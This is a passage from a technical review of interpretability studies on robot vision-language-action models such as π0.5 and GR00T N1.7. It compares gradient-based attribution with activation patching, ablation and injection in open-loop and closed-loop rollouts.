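Each model has two parts. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. A second transformer, the action expert, uses the resulting activations to produce a short sequence of future movements. The action expert never receives the instruction directly, so the instruction can affect the movements only through these activations.

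The action expert produces movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into actions. Training mixes a demonstrated sequence of movements $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v^\star = x_1 - x_0 .$$

The action expert receives the mixture $x_t$ and learns to predict the velocity $v^\star$, which points from the noise to the demonstration. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise and takes several steps along its predicted velocities. If the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the right action is 0.8, the velocity is 1.2, and four steps of 0.3 reach the action.

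The two models differ in how language reaches the action expert. In π0.5 (Black, Brown et al., 2025), the vision-language model and the action expert each have 18 layers. At every layer, the action expert attends to its own 50 future actions and the vision-language model's activations for the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The image activations have already attended to the instruction, so they can carry information about it too. The vision-language model receives nothing from the action expert. The action expert generates the robot's movements in ten flow-matching steps.

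GR00T N1.7 runs its vision-language model first and passes the final activations to a 32-layer action expert. The expert's layers alternate between cross-attention, which reads those activations, and self-attention, which only exchanges information within the expert. A mask lets the expert read the activations for the words only at every fourth layer (0, 4, 8 and so on). The expert takes four flow-matching steps by default, and Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* notes that the activations that the cross-attention layers read don't change between steps.

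### Altered instructions and recorded demonstrations

Wulff and Cangelosi used LIBERO-10, a set of ten household tasks for a simulated robot arm, and versions of both models that developers had fine-tuned on it. They drew 10,000 moments at random from 378 recorded demonstrations. For each moment, they gave the models the recorded images and joint positions, with either the original instruction or an altered one.

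| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup", or "put" becomes "place" |
| More general word | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" |
| Opposite direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "trombone" |
| Empty instruction | no words at all |

Some of the replacements are poor matches, such as "kiln" for "stove" and "can" as a more general word for "caddy". The effects of synonyms may therefore come partly from changes in meaning. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 10,000 moments come from ten tasks with only ten original instructions. The test of directions covers even fewer instructions, since Wulff and Cangelosi left out those without a directional word.

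They ran the model on the altered instruction and replaced the output of one attention layer in the action expert with its output under the original instruction. This is a test of sufficiency. The metric $\mathcal{M}$ is the squared distance between the predicted velocity and the velocity towards the recorded demonstration:

$$\text{effect} = \mathcal{M}(\text{altered run with the layer restored}) - \mathcal{M}(\text{altered run}) .$$

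Since $\mathcal{M}$ is an error, a negative effect means that restoring the layer brought the prediction closer to the demonstration. Suppose the correct velocity is 1.2, the model predicts 0.9 with the altered instruction, and restoring one layer raises the prediction to 1.0. The error falls from 0.09 to 0.04, so the effect is −0.05. Attribution patching estimates this effect from the gradient in the altered run.

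Restoring one layer leaves the altered instruction in place everywhere else. In π0.5, the other 17 layers still read activations computed from the wrong words, and in GR00T N1.7, most or all of the eight layers that read language still receive the wrong words. A small effect from restoring a layer therefore doesn't rule out that the layer uses the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't test this by restoring layers in groups.

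### Which alterations mattered, and where

The researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of every layer, then patched a selection of layers. In GR00T N1.7, where the two methods agreed, reversing a direction had the largest effects, especially at layers 3, 5 and 7. The effects of the other alterations were almost identical up to layer 7 and began to differ between layers 9 and 17. In the late layers, the empty instruction had the largest effect. Language had most of its influence in layers 0 to 10.

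Effects were higher at the odd-numbered layers, which are the self-attention layers just after each cross-attention layer. The paper's abstract places the sensitivity in the cross-attention layers, but its detailed results fit an account in which language enters at a cross-attention layer and has its largest measured effect at the next layer. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the mask on language causes the peak at layer 5, but they didn't change the mask to test this. They treat the link between architecture and sensitivity as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

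GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to changed nouns than to changed verbs. But replacing the noun with the name of an object that wasn't in the scene ("trombone") had about the same effect as replacing it with a synonym ("cup"). If the action expert relied on the noun to find its target, the absent object should have disrupted its prediction much more than the synonym did.

For π0.5, the gradient estimates put the strongest effects in the first few layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. They also suggest slightly more sensitivity to verbs than to nouns. The evidence for these details is weak because the estimates didn't track the effects of activation patching. The evidence that directions matter is stronger, since patching also found large effects for them.

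Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that GR00T N1.7 is the more sensitive model overall because it shows larger effects. That comparison is also doubtful, because the size of a squared error depends on how each model scales its actions, and the effects are not expressed as a share of the total error that the altered instruction caused.

### Agreement in one model and not the other

Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two methods using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, and the rank correlation. The numbers of comparisons below are inferred from the p-values. These numbers are consistent with 14 layers of GR00T N1.7 and nine of π0.5, each tested under seven conditions, with verbs and nouns counted separately for synonyms and general words.

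| Model | Comparisons | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 98 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 63 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without directions | 54 | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The difference between the models is too large to be explained by noise. Even if all 63 comparisons for π0.5 were independent, a measured correlation of 0.089 would be compatible with a true correlation of at most about 0.33.

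For GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimates correlate strongly with the true effects, but this supports slightly less than Wulff and Cangelosi claim. They write that the gradient closely approximates both the size and the order of the true effects. However, a correlation doesn't test size, since estimates that were all half the true values would still have a correlation of 1. The correlation also pools layers and alterations. Most alterations had similar effects in the early layers, so the agreement may be more about which layers matter than which words do.

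In π0.5, the most striking failures were gradient estimates with the wrong sign. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while patching gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35, at least 38 times larger in magnitude. Restoring the original activations brought the model's prediction much closer to the demonstration, but the gradient estimates implied that it would change almost nothing or make the prediction slightly worse.

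Directions don't explain the whole disagreement. Leaving them out raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which Wulff and Cangelosi describe as an improvement of about 2.5 times. With so few comparisons, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the Pearson correlation barely changed.

The paper is also inconsistent about where the other errors occur. According to one passage, the two methods diverge most in early layers, such as 0, 1 and 5. According to another, apart from directions, the gradient works reasonably well in early layers and increasingly underestimates the effects in later ones.

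Wulff and Cangelosi's main explanation is that a linear estimate gets less accurate further from the output, because a change there passes through more nonlinear layers. This fits the first passage but conflicts with the second, and it can't explain the difference between the models on its own. GR00T N1.7's estimates were accurate even though its action expert has 32 layers to π0.5's 18 and its largest effects are in early layers, where a change passes through more layers than any change in π0.5.

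For directions, they suggest a threshold or saturation, like the saturated attention that causes attribution patching to miss components in language models. This is plausible because π0.5's action expert uses attention at every layer to select information from the instruction. But they didn't measure attention weights or track how the error changed as an activation moved gradually from its altered value to its original one.

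The estimates for π0.5 are far too small and sometimes have the wrong sign, which the squared error in the metric cannot explain. In the earlier example, the slope of the error at a prediction of 0.9 is $2(0.9 - 1.2) = -0.6$. Raising the prediction to 1.0 has an estimated effect of −0.06 and a true effect of −0.05. Raising it to 1.2 has an estimated effect of −0.18 and a true effect of −0.09. If the rest of the network were linear, the estimate would have the right sign and be at most twice the true effect for any patch that moves the prediction towards the demonstration without passing it. The errors in π0.5 must therefore come from inside the network or from the way the two quantities were computed.

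Patching only 1% of the change, as in the earlier check for attention-head ablations, could separate these possibilities. If the result matches the gradient, the network responds nonlinearly somewhere between the small change and the full one. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be a programming mistake or rounding. Rounding is a real possibility because the models ran at the limited numerical precision of their public releases. A difference in units, such as summing over positions in one method and averaging in the other, would not explain the mismatch, because multiplying all the estimates by a constant leaves both correlations unchanged.

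The choice of layers adds to the uncertainty about π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi used the gradient estimates to decide which layers to patch, which is sensible when the estimates are good. Here they were poor, and about half of the layers in π0.5's action expert apparently went unpatched, some of which could have large effects.

Researchers don't need the gradient to measure the effects of whole layers at this scale. Patching each of the 18 layers under seven conditions takes 126 runs of the action expert for each recorded moment. The action expert has only 300 million parameters, and the vision-language model never attends to it, so the vision-language model's activations need computing only once per instruction. Patching a few hundred recorded moments would give exact effects for every layer. The gradient saves much more work on questions about individual neurons or positions, but these results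 are a reason to check a random sample of those by patching before trusting the gradient's estimates in a new model.

### The sign of the late-layer effects

In both models, the main early effects were positive, but some of the last layers had negative effects. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the negative effects might reflect self-repair, in which an altered instruction accidentally brings the activations closer to the correct movement.

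Under their own definition, the sign means the reverse. A negative effect means that restoring the original instruction's activation reduced the error, as expected if the layer uses the instruction. The positive effects in early layers are surprising because they mean that restoring the activation made the prediction worse. Either this happened, perhaps because a single restored layer conflicts with all the others, or the published plots have the opposite sign from the equations. The correlations for each model are the same in both cases, as long as both methods used the same sign convention, but any claim about which layers help the robot follow its instruction depends on which case is true.

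### Large effects with little change in representation

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each alteration changed the action expert's internal activations, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA checks whether inputs that had similar activations under the original instruction still have similar activations under the altered one. A value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged.

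In GR00T N1.7, synonyms changed this pattern least and empty instructions changed it most. CKA also dipped every four layers, matching the layers that read language. The exception was reversed directions, which had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but changed CKA little. In π0.5, CKA stayed high for most alterations and fell visibly only for empty instructions and reversed directions, so there was no clear mismatch between CKA and the predicted movement.

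This is consistent, because a small change can have a large effect if the output is sensitive to changes in that direction. Wulff and Cangelosi propose that "left" and "right" have similar internal representations because they occur in similar contexts, and that the action expert is very sensitive to the small difference between them. They did not measure the distance between those representations.

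CKA could also have missed a large change. Suppose an activation is 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, and reversing the direction in the instruction raises it to 6, 7 and 8. CKA first subtracts the average from each set, leaving −1, 0 and 1 in both cases, so the similarity score is perfect. Swapping "left" and "right" might likewise shift a task's activations by about the same amount at every moment. An empty instruction instead removes the differences in wording between the ten tasks, which is a kind of change CKA can detect.

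Measuring the average distance between the original and altered activations would show which explanation is right. Comparing all the alterations on the same tasks would also help, because the CKA values for directions come only from tasks whose instructions contain a directional word.

### From a predicted movement to a robot's behaviour

These effects show where the instruction influences the next predicted movement on recorded data. They don't show that either model understood the instruction, because the metric always compares the prediction with the original demonstration. If the demonstration shows the robot placing a mug on the left plate and the altered instruction says "right plate", a model that follows the new instruction will predict a different movement from the demonstrated one, and its error will rise. The error will also rise if the new word merely disrupts the prediction.

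The tests were also open loop, so they can't show whether a changed prediction would make the robot fail. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that in complete rollouts on the same ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded 86.4% of the time with the correct instruction and 56.6% with an empty one.

The choice of tasks may understate how much the models can use language. In LIBERO, the arrangement of objects often reveals what the robot should do, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that the models it tested tend to ignore the instruction completely. The models could be more sensitive to language in a kitchen where the same scene allows many different tasks.

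Wulff and Cangelosi suggest comparing predictions with the movement that the altered instruction calls for. For "right plate", that means recording a second demonstration in which the mug goes to the right. If changing the word moves the prediction towards the second demonstration, the model has used the word correctly. If the prediction moves away from both demonstrations, the word had an effect but the model didn't follow it.

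## Changing a robot model's internals while the robot acts

Wulff and Cangelosi tested their models in an open loop, so no prediction could affect what the model saw next. On a working robot, feedback can cancel a disturbance or make it grow, as with the simulated car's steering errors. Researchers therefore can't infer the effect on behaviour from the effect on one action, and have to measure it in complete rollouts.

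### How feedback changes the size of an effect

Suppose a robot tries to keep its position $x$ at zero while a constant push $d$ disturbs it at every step:

$$x(t+1) = 1.4\,x(t) + u(t) + d, \qquad u(t) = -(0.5 + 0.3)\,x(t) .$$

Without a controller, any error would grow by 40% per step. The command $u$ comes from two components, with gains of 0.5 and 0.3. When both work, the next position is $0.6x + d$, and $x$ settles at $2.5d$. Ablating the 0.3 component changes the next position to $0.9x + d$, and $x$ settles at $10d$. Ablating the 0.5 component changes it to $1.1x + d$, and $x$ grows without limit. The table gives the position, starting from zero, in multiples of $d$.

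| Steps | Intact | Without the 0.3 component | Without the 0.5 component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 57 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 1,164 |

On a single recorded step, the two ablations change the command by $0.3x$ and $0.5x$. The command is linear, so gradient times activation gives the same two values. Neither method can show that the robot is stable after one ablation and unstable after the other. Stability depends on whether the remaining gain exceeds 0.4, a threshold that is set by the robot's body and can't be learned from the controller alone.

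Feedback can also make an effect disappear. If a fault adds an error to the command on one step, the intact controller shrinks the resulting displacement to 60% of its previous size on each later step, so 8% is left after five steps.

### Gradients through a whole rollout

In principle, researchers could differentiate the outcome of the whole rollout instead of one action. In the example, the position settles at $d/(k - 0.4)$, where $k$ is the total gain, and the slope at $k = 0.8$ is $-6.25d$. The gradient predicts that removing the 0.3 component will move the resting position from $2.5d$ to $4.4d$, but it actually moves to $10d$. For the 0.5 component, the gradient predicts a resting position of $5.6d$, but the robot never settles and its position grows without limit. This gradient includes the feedback, but a linear approximation at $k = 0.8$ does not show that the robot becomes unstable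 when $k$ falls to 0.4.

Long rollouts add a numerical problem because gradients can become very small or very large. Each step multiplies the effect of a small change in the starting position by 0.6 in the intact robot and by 1.1 in the damaged robot, which lacks the 0.5 component. After 50 steps, the gradient with respect to the starting position is about $10^{-11}$ in the intact robot and 117 in the damaged one.

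Contact makes gradients misleading even over one step. When a finger is 1 mm above a table, the gradient of the contact force with respect to the finger's height is zero. But if the table pushes back with 10 newtons for each millimetre the finger presses into it, lowering the finger by 2 mm produces a force of 10 newtons. A ReLU unit that is switched off causes the same error inside a network.

On a physical robot, backpropagation stops at the command because the derivatives of physical objects, such as the table or the cup, aren't available. Researchers could instead change a component slightly and run the robot again, but small effects take many trials to detect. At a success rate near 80%, reliably detecting a one-percentage-point change takes roughly 25,000 rollouts per condition. The rollout experiments below make large changes inside the model instead.

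### Replaying one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts, almost all in simulation. In their main test, they recorded a model's activations while it completed one task. They then gave the model a different scene and instruction and replaced its activations at every time step with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at the positions of all 50 future actions.

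The override rate is how often the resulting movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one, leaving out near-ties.

| Model (simulation) | Episodes | Success on the requested task | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |

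Without the injection, π0.5 completes about 90% of these tasks. The override rates depend on the measure of resemblance. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were near-ties, and with ties included, the lowest of the three high rates is 52.8%. GR00T's rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when the measure compares the velocity of the arm's tip instead of the commands.

As a control, Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into π0.5. In 200 episodes the override rate was 45.5%, close to chance. The content of the injected activations must therefore matter, since random activations of the same size did not make the robot carry out the recorded task.

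They conclude that the model holds "motor programs" tied to fixed locations in the workspace, but the replay test supports this only weakly. Layer 17 is the last of the expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0), so only a final normalisation and a projection come between its activations and the robot's movements. Overwriting that layer at every position therefore comes close to playing back the recorded movements, which would make the robot reach for the recorded location whatever its network represents. A better test would inject activations early enough for the rest of the network to adapt them to the new scene.

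Another of their experiments comes closer to this. They gave π0.5 an empty instruction and replaced its vision-language model's activations with those from a run with the correct instruction. The action expert still had to compute the movements. In 50 episodes per set of tasks, success rose from 6% to 80% on tasks where the same scene allows several goals, and from 22% to 70% on tasks with varied objects. On a third set it rose from 62% to 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment tests sufficiency in a closed loop, and its results support the view that the vision-language model supplies the goal.

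### Zeroing layers and single features

Grant and colleagues zeroed different parts of the computation in different models. In X-VLA and in the action expert of GR00T N1.5, they zeroed the whole residual stream at a single layer, which also deleted everything the earlier layers had contributed. Success fell to 0% whichever layer they chose. In SmolVLA's expert, they zeroed only what one layer's MLP added to the stream, and success fell much less, for example from 87.6% to 76.5% on one set of tasks. Because the interventions differed, these results can't show that SmolVLA is more robust. The 0% results are also weak evidence about any particular layer, and Grant and colleagues call such results upper bounds on a layer's importance.

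They also ablated features smaller than a layer, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $z$ holds the strengths of the features and $W$ holds their directions, the ablation sets some strengths to zero, giving $z'$, and adds only the difference to the original activation $h$:

$$h' = h + W(z' - z) .$$

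Adding only the difference keeps whatever part of $h$ the autoencoder failed to capture. Grant and colleagues chose features that were more active on tasks involving a given concept, such as an object or a direction of motion. Ablating one feature had no effect on success for 28% of concept-task pairs in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They take this as a sign that several features carry the same concept. But some ablations may have had no effect simply because the feature was inactive, since each activation uses only 64 features.

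One version of the autoencoders also had a good open-loop score that failed to predict behaviour. It averaged the activations over π0.5's 50 future actions before rewriting them. Its error in reproducing the averaged activations was at most 5% of their variance, which would normally count as a good fit. When its output replaced the real activations during rollouts, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

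### Retraining, masking and injecting in one model

*EWAM* (2026), from Yinwang Intelligent Technology, presents a robot model of the same name. The model has an expert for language and the current image, an expert that predicts future video frames, and an action expert that can attend to both at each of its 30 layers. The researchers tested in simulation whether the action expert needs the predicted frames by retraining the model, masking parts of it and injecting wrong content.

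They trained variants that had no robot pretraining and lacked access to some of this information. They also masked the same kinds of information in one finished, pretrained model, but only while it ran. The run-time tests covered 50 tasks with 100 episodes each and used the same random seeds in every condition.

| What the action expert could not attend to | Retrained without it | Masked in the finished model |
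|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full model) | 83% | 92.80% |
| Language and image features, layers 0–9 | 78% | 76.53% |
| All video, layers 0–9 | | 91.98% |
| Observed frame only, layers 10–19 | | 81.40% |
| Future frames only, layers 10–19 | | 3.55% |
| All video, layers 10–19 | 78% | 0.25% |
| All video, layers 20–29 | | 65.82% |

A model retrained without video in the middle layers still succeeded 78% of the time, whereas the finished model almost always failed without it. As with the walking robot's sensors, one controller can learn to work without something that another relies on completely. Only the finished model had robot pretraining, so the two columns have different baselines and the drops in success rate aren't directly comparable.

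The masking results also show that attention weights are a poor measure of importance. Video received 14.1% of the action expert's attention in layers 0–9 and 15.3% in layers 20–29, but masking video lowered performance by 0.8 percentage points in the early layers and 27 in the late ones.

Masking also has a replacement problem, because attention weights sum to 1 and removing some sources normally raises the weights of the others. If future frames held a quarter of a token's attention, masking them would raise every other weight by a third. The drop to 3.55% could be partly due to this unfamiliar mixture rather than the loss of the predictions.

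The injection experiment addresses this by supplying future frames whose content is wrong. For each of five tasks, the researchers stored the middle layers' future-frame activations from one successful rollout. They then inserted these activations into five rollouts with different starting conditions, but only the first three times the model computed a set of movements. All 25 rollouts had succeeded without the injection, but only four succeeded with it.

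In the bottle task, the robot should use its right arm if the bottle's opening faces left and its left arm if the opening faces right. The stored activations came from a rollout that used the right arm, and all five injected rollouts began with the right arm. In the two where that was the correct arm, the first grasp missed, but once the injection ended the robot found the bottle again and picked it up. The other three failed. The choice of arm is better evidence than the fall in success, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to produce the same specific mistake every time.

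### From one-step patches to a smaller model

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) connects open-loop patching to closed-loop performance. The researchers studied π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, in which the action expert receives information from the vision-language model at every layer. They patched these connections at the first time step of an episode and calculated the arm's path from the predicted commands. Let $\tau_o$ be the original path, $\tau_p$ the path after patching, and $\tau_r$ the path when the instruction names the other object in the scene. Their score is

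$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_p - \tau_o,\; \tau_r - \tau_o\rangle}{\|\tau_r - \tau_o\|^2} .$$

If the other object is 20 cm to the right and the patch shifts the robot's whole path halfway toward the path to that object, $E$ is 0.5. $E$ doesn't count movement at right angles to the difference between the two paths, so the researchers also measured total displacement, which peaked at the same layers.

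In MolmoBot, patching only the connection at layer 24 gave a score above 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave almost 0.7. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 also had narrow peaks. Patching all the other connections together still had an appreciable effect.

Patching redirected the arm when the two objects swapped places but the instruction stayed the same. When the instruction changed too, so that the target stayed in the same place, patching moved the path by no more than 2.2% of the distance. The connections therefore seem to give the action expert a location that the vision-language model works out from the current image. These results are hard to reconcile with a model that simply recalls a stored position for each task, at least on these 13 pairs of objects.

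The researchers then trained versions of MolmoBot with most of the 36 connections removed and tested each one on the same 3,000 simulated episodes.

| Connections kept | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | From the start | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | From the start | 45.6% |
| Layer 24 | Further training of the released model | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Further training of the released model | 17.8% |

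Keeping three connections cut the computation for each set of movements by 33%. The one-step patches helped identify which connections a working model needs, even for later stages such as grasping and placing. Every smaller version was either trained further or trained from scratch, so the result doesn't show that the released model doesn't use the other 33 connections.

Layer 12 is also a weak control, because a model that reads only layer 12 gets the output of 13 layers of visual processing, compared with 25 for layer 24. A version that read only layer 30 would better test whether the peak itself matters or whether any late layer would do.

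### Masking parts of the camera image

Researchers can also intervene on the image instead of the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blurred random parts of π0.5's camera images and measured how much the predicted action changed. With $m_{ik} = 0$ if mask $k$ hides region $i$ and 1 otherwise, $a_k$ for the action under that mask and $a^*$ for the original action, the region's score is

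$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{ik})\,\|a_k - a^*\|^2 ,$$

where $N = 100$ is the number of masks and $1 - p$ is the chance that a mask hides any given region. The score averages the change in action over the masks that hide the region. An irrelevant region doesn't score zero, because those masks also hide other things. If hiding a cup changes the action by 1 and masks hide each region half the time, the cup scores 1 and a blank wall scores 0.5. The ranking is still right on average.

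Zhang and colleagues compared this score with attention weights and with the size of each image token's activation. They altered the background and checked whether larger changes in the action came with larger changes in each explanation. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the masking score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for activation size.

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare masking with gradient maps, and they mention a gradient-based version only as future work, so their result doesn't show that masking explains robot models better than gradients do. The test also favours masking, because masking scores come from changes in the action. The two methods they compared with masking were at a further disadvantage, because both were taken from the image encoder, which runs before the model combines the image with the instruction.

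They also proposed using the scores to predict generalisation. For each task, they calculated what share of the top-scoring 10% of the image was irrelevant background. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share correlated at −0.77 with the success rate, so π0.5 tended to fail more often on tasks where its actions depended more on the background.

The association is promising, but it doesn't yet show that background scores predict how well a model will generalise. The 10% cutoff gave the strongest correlation of the five tested. The 41 tasks include 18 that the model had trained on, where it succeeded 59% of the time, and 23 that it hadn't, where it succeeded 24% of the time. Any difference in background scores between those groups would contribute to the correlation, even if the scores couldn't predict which new tasks would go well. A stricter test would score several models on familiar tasks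 and check whether the scores predict which model does best on new ones. The scoring was open loop and took about five seconds per decision, which is too slow for monitoring a moving robot.

### What a success rate leaves out

A rollout is usually scored as a success or failure, and very different behaviour can receive the same score. In the earlier example, suppose a trial fails when the robot finishes more than $12d$ from its target. Ablating the 0.3 component then leaves the success rate at 100%, even though the final error is four times larger. If the limit is $5d$, the same ablation reduces the success rate to zero. If the robot already fails every trial without ablation, no ablation can lower the success rate, as with GPT-2's arithmetic.

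Grant and colleagues injected activations from another task into either SmolVLA's action expert or its vision-language model, and success was 0% in both cases. The arm reached for the wrong place when they changed the action expert, but stalled until time ran out when they changed the vision-language model. This difference, visible only in the trajectories, suggests that the two parts have different roles.

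Success rates are more informative when the intact and ablated models start from the same conditions. Suppose the intact model succeeds in 160 of 200 episodes and the ablated one in 150. If both start from the same 200 scenes with the same random seeds, the researcher can see which episodes changed. Ten new failures and no new successes would happen by chance about once in 500 experiments. Forty new failures and thirty new successes could easily happen by chance, but they give the same totals, so the researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases without matching.

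Scenes matched across conditions still have to vary between episodes. Grant and colleagues tested π0.5 with empty instructions for 500 episodes per condition, 50 on each of ten tasks, but a software setting gave all 50 episodes of a task the same starting layout. The results are therefore precise for those ten layouts but much less certain for others.

### Trials on physical robots

Two of these studies also tested π0.5 on real arms. Grant and colleagues trained it further on seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e, an industrial arm, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then repeated the replay test between two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The table shows how often the arm carried out the recorded task instead of the requested one.

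| Injected activations (hardware) | Stacking recorded, toy requested | Toy recorded, stacking requested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

They next moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded task. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position, so the intact model can follow a moved object, at least in this set-up. With the injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing. They had also reused the random noise from which the recorded movements started, which makes the test even more like playing back the old commands. The 50 misses therefore show what the injected activations encode, not how the model normally behaves.

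*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* compared two trained versions of π0.5 on a real arm, one with all 18 connections and one with only those for layers 14 to 16. The full version succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the restricted one in 67. That difference has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the restricted version could be up to 10 points worse. With the restricted version, successes fell from 15 to 10 out of 20 at putting a marker in a mug and rose from 3 to 8 out of 10 at putting a mug in a bin.

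The restricted version also finished faster, typically in 26.5 seconds instead of 34.9. It used only 5% less computation, so most of the difference must come from how the arm moved. But the times cover only successful trials, so a version that fails on the slowest trials will look faster.

Trials on a physical robot cannot be matched exactly, because people put the objects back by hand, and lighting and wear change over a day. Alternating between conditions keeps such changes from affecting one condition more than the other.

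Injecting arbitrary activations into a real arm is also risky. Grant and colleagues report that random injections made the UR10e move incoherently. Researchers can first use simulation to rule out the most dangerous interventions, and limits on speed, force and reach should work independently of the network under test. But these limits change the experiment. A cap on the arm's travel would stop the runaway robot in the earlier example and could make a destabilising ablation look tolerable, so researchers need to record every time a limit takes effect.

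Starting with a weaker intervention is sensible but can give false reassurance. Halving the component with gain 0.5 leaves a total gain of 0.55, and the robot settles $6.7d$ from its target, with no sign that removing the whole component would make it move ever farther away. Short interventions are safer. After five steps without the component, the robot is only $6.1d$ from its target, but each step is 10% longer than the one before, which is enough to identify the instability and stop the trial.

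## What agreement between gradients and ablation shows

The rollout experiments on robot models changed activations without computing gradients, so they can't show whether the two methods agree. Only five of the eight cases allow a direct comparison.

| Case | What researchers removed or replaced | Gradient score | Agreement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching language models | Heads, neurons or connections, using values from a contrasting prompt | Gradient times change in activation | Good for most heads, with errors of 18% to 61% on the five most important | Curvature, such as saturated attention |
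| Sorting and reversing lists (Ye) | Heads and MLPs, using means or zeros | Size of the weight gradient | Rank correlation 0.72 on reversal, 0.27 on sorting | The score doesn't estimate an ablation, and some heads may be redundant |
| Backup heads in GPT-2 small (Gong and colleagues) | Single heads, before and after removing the name movers | Several | Both weak in the intact model, both strong on the change | A dormant backup has no effect until it switches on |
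| Copying in GPT-2 small (Huang) | Single heads, using zeros | None | No comparison | |
| Fly vision model (Dhawan) | Single connections, using held-out means | Strength times gradient, with or without a replacement term | 0.87 with the term, 0.13 without | Replacement value |
| Walking robot (Yu and colleagues) | Sensors, by retraining | Integrated gradients from zero | No comparison | Retraining asks what a new controller can learn |
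| Instructions to robot models (Wulff and Cangelosi) | One layer's output, restored to its original value | Gradient times change in activation | 0.97 in GR00T N1.7, 0.10 in π0.5 | Unexplained |
| Robot models in rollouts | Layers, features and connections | None | No comparison | Backpropagation stops at a physical robot's command |

These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often the methods agree in general. Agreement tended to be high when the gradient score estimated the effect of the intervention the researcher then carried out. Dhawan's result is the clearest evidence for this, because only the replacement term changed between the two scores. But matching the score to the intervention doesn't guarantee agreement, since Wulff and Cangelosi used the same procedure on both robot models and it worked on only one.

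### When agreement is arithmetic

Two methods confirm each other only if one could have contradicted the other. For one kind of gradient score, that is impossible. Take a component with actual value $a_i$ and replacement value $r$, and move it from $r$ to $a_i$ while every other component in its layer stays at its actual value:

$$h(t) = F(a_1, \dots, r + t(a_i - r), \dots, a_n), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

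The integrated gradient along this path is the integral of $h'(t)$, so

$$(a_i - r)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,dt \;=\; \int_0^1 h'(t)\,dt \;=\; h(1) - h(0) \;=\; F(a) - F(a_1, \dots, r, \dots, a_n) .$$

The right-hand side is the ablation effect. The equation extends the earlier formula for single ablations to any replacement value, and follows from completeness on a path where only one component changes. It also holds for ReLU networks, because kinks in a continuous function don't break it. The two numbers will match even if the researcher has chosen a poor metric, picked the wrong component or doesn't understand the network.

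McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, encountered this identity while testing small transformers that keep track of nested brackets. McCann planned to use attribution patching to predict the effect of replacing each component's output with its mean, and to require a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects. In five networks the correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, changing only the component under test, and every correlation rose above 0.9995.

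McCann acknowledges that this success is tautological and that it checks only the numerical calculation. The exact values are identical, so the correlation of 0.98 in Pythia-70M must fall short of 1 because of the 32-point approximation or numerical error. McCann still recommends the method as the default way to predict patching effects in trained models. That is hard to justify, because computing 32 gradients for one component takes about as much computation as 96 forward passes, while the ablation gives the exact answer in one forward pass.

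The failure of attribution patching is more informative. With ten components per network, a correlation weaker than about 0.63 could easily arise by chance, so the results suggest that the estimates were uninformative about the components' order, not that they reliably reversed it. McCann attributes this to training, which leaves the gradient small and noisy.

A short argument supports that explanation. Multiplying a component's output by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the weights that produce it. At a minimum of the average training loss, no small change in the weights alters the loss, so

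$$\mathbb{E}[a \cdot g] = 0$$

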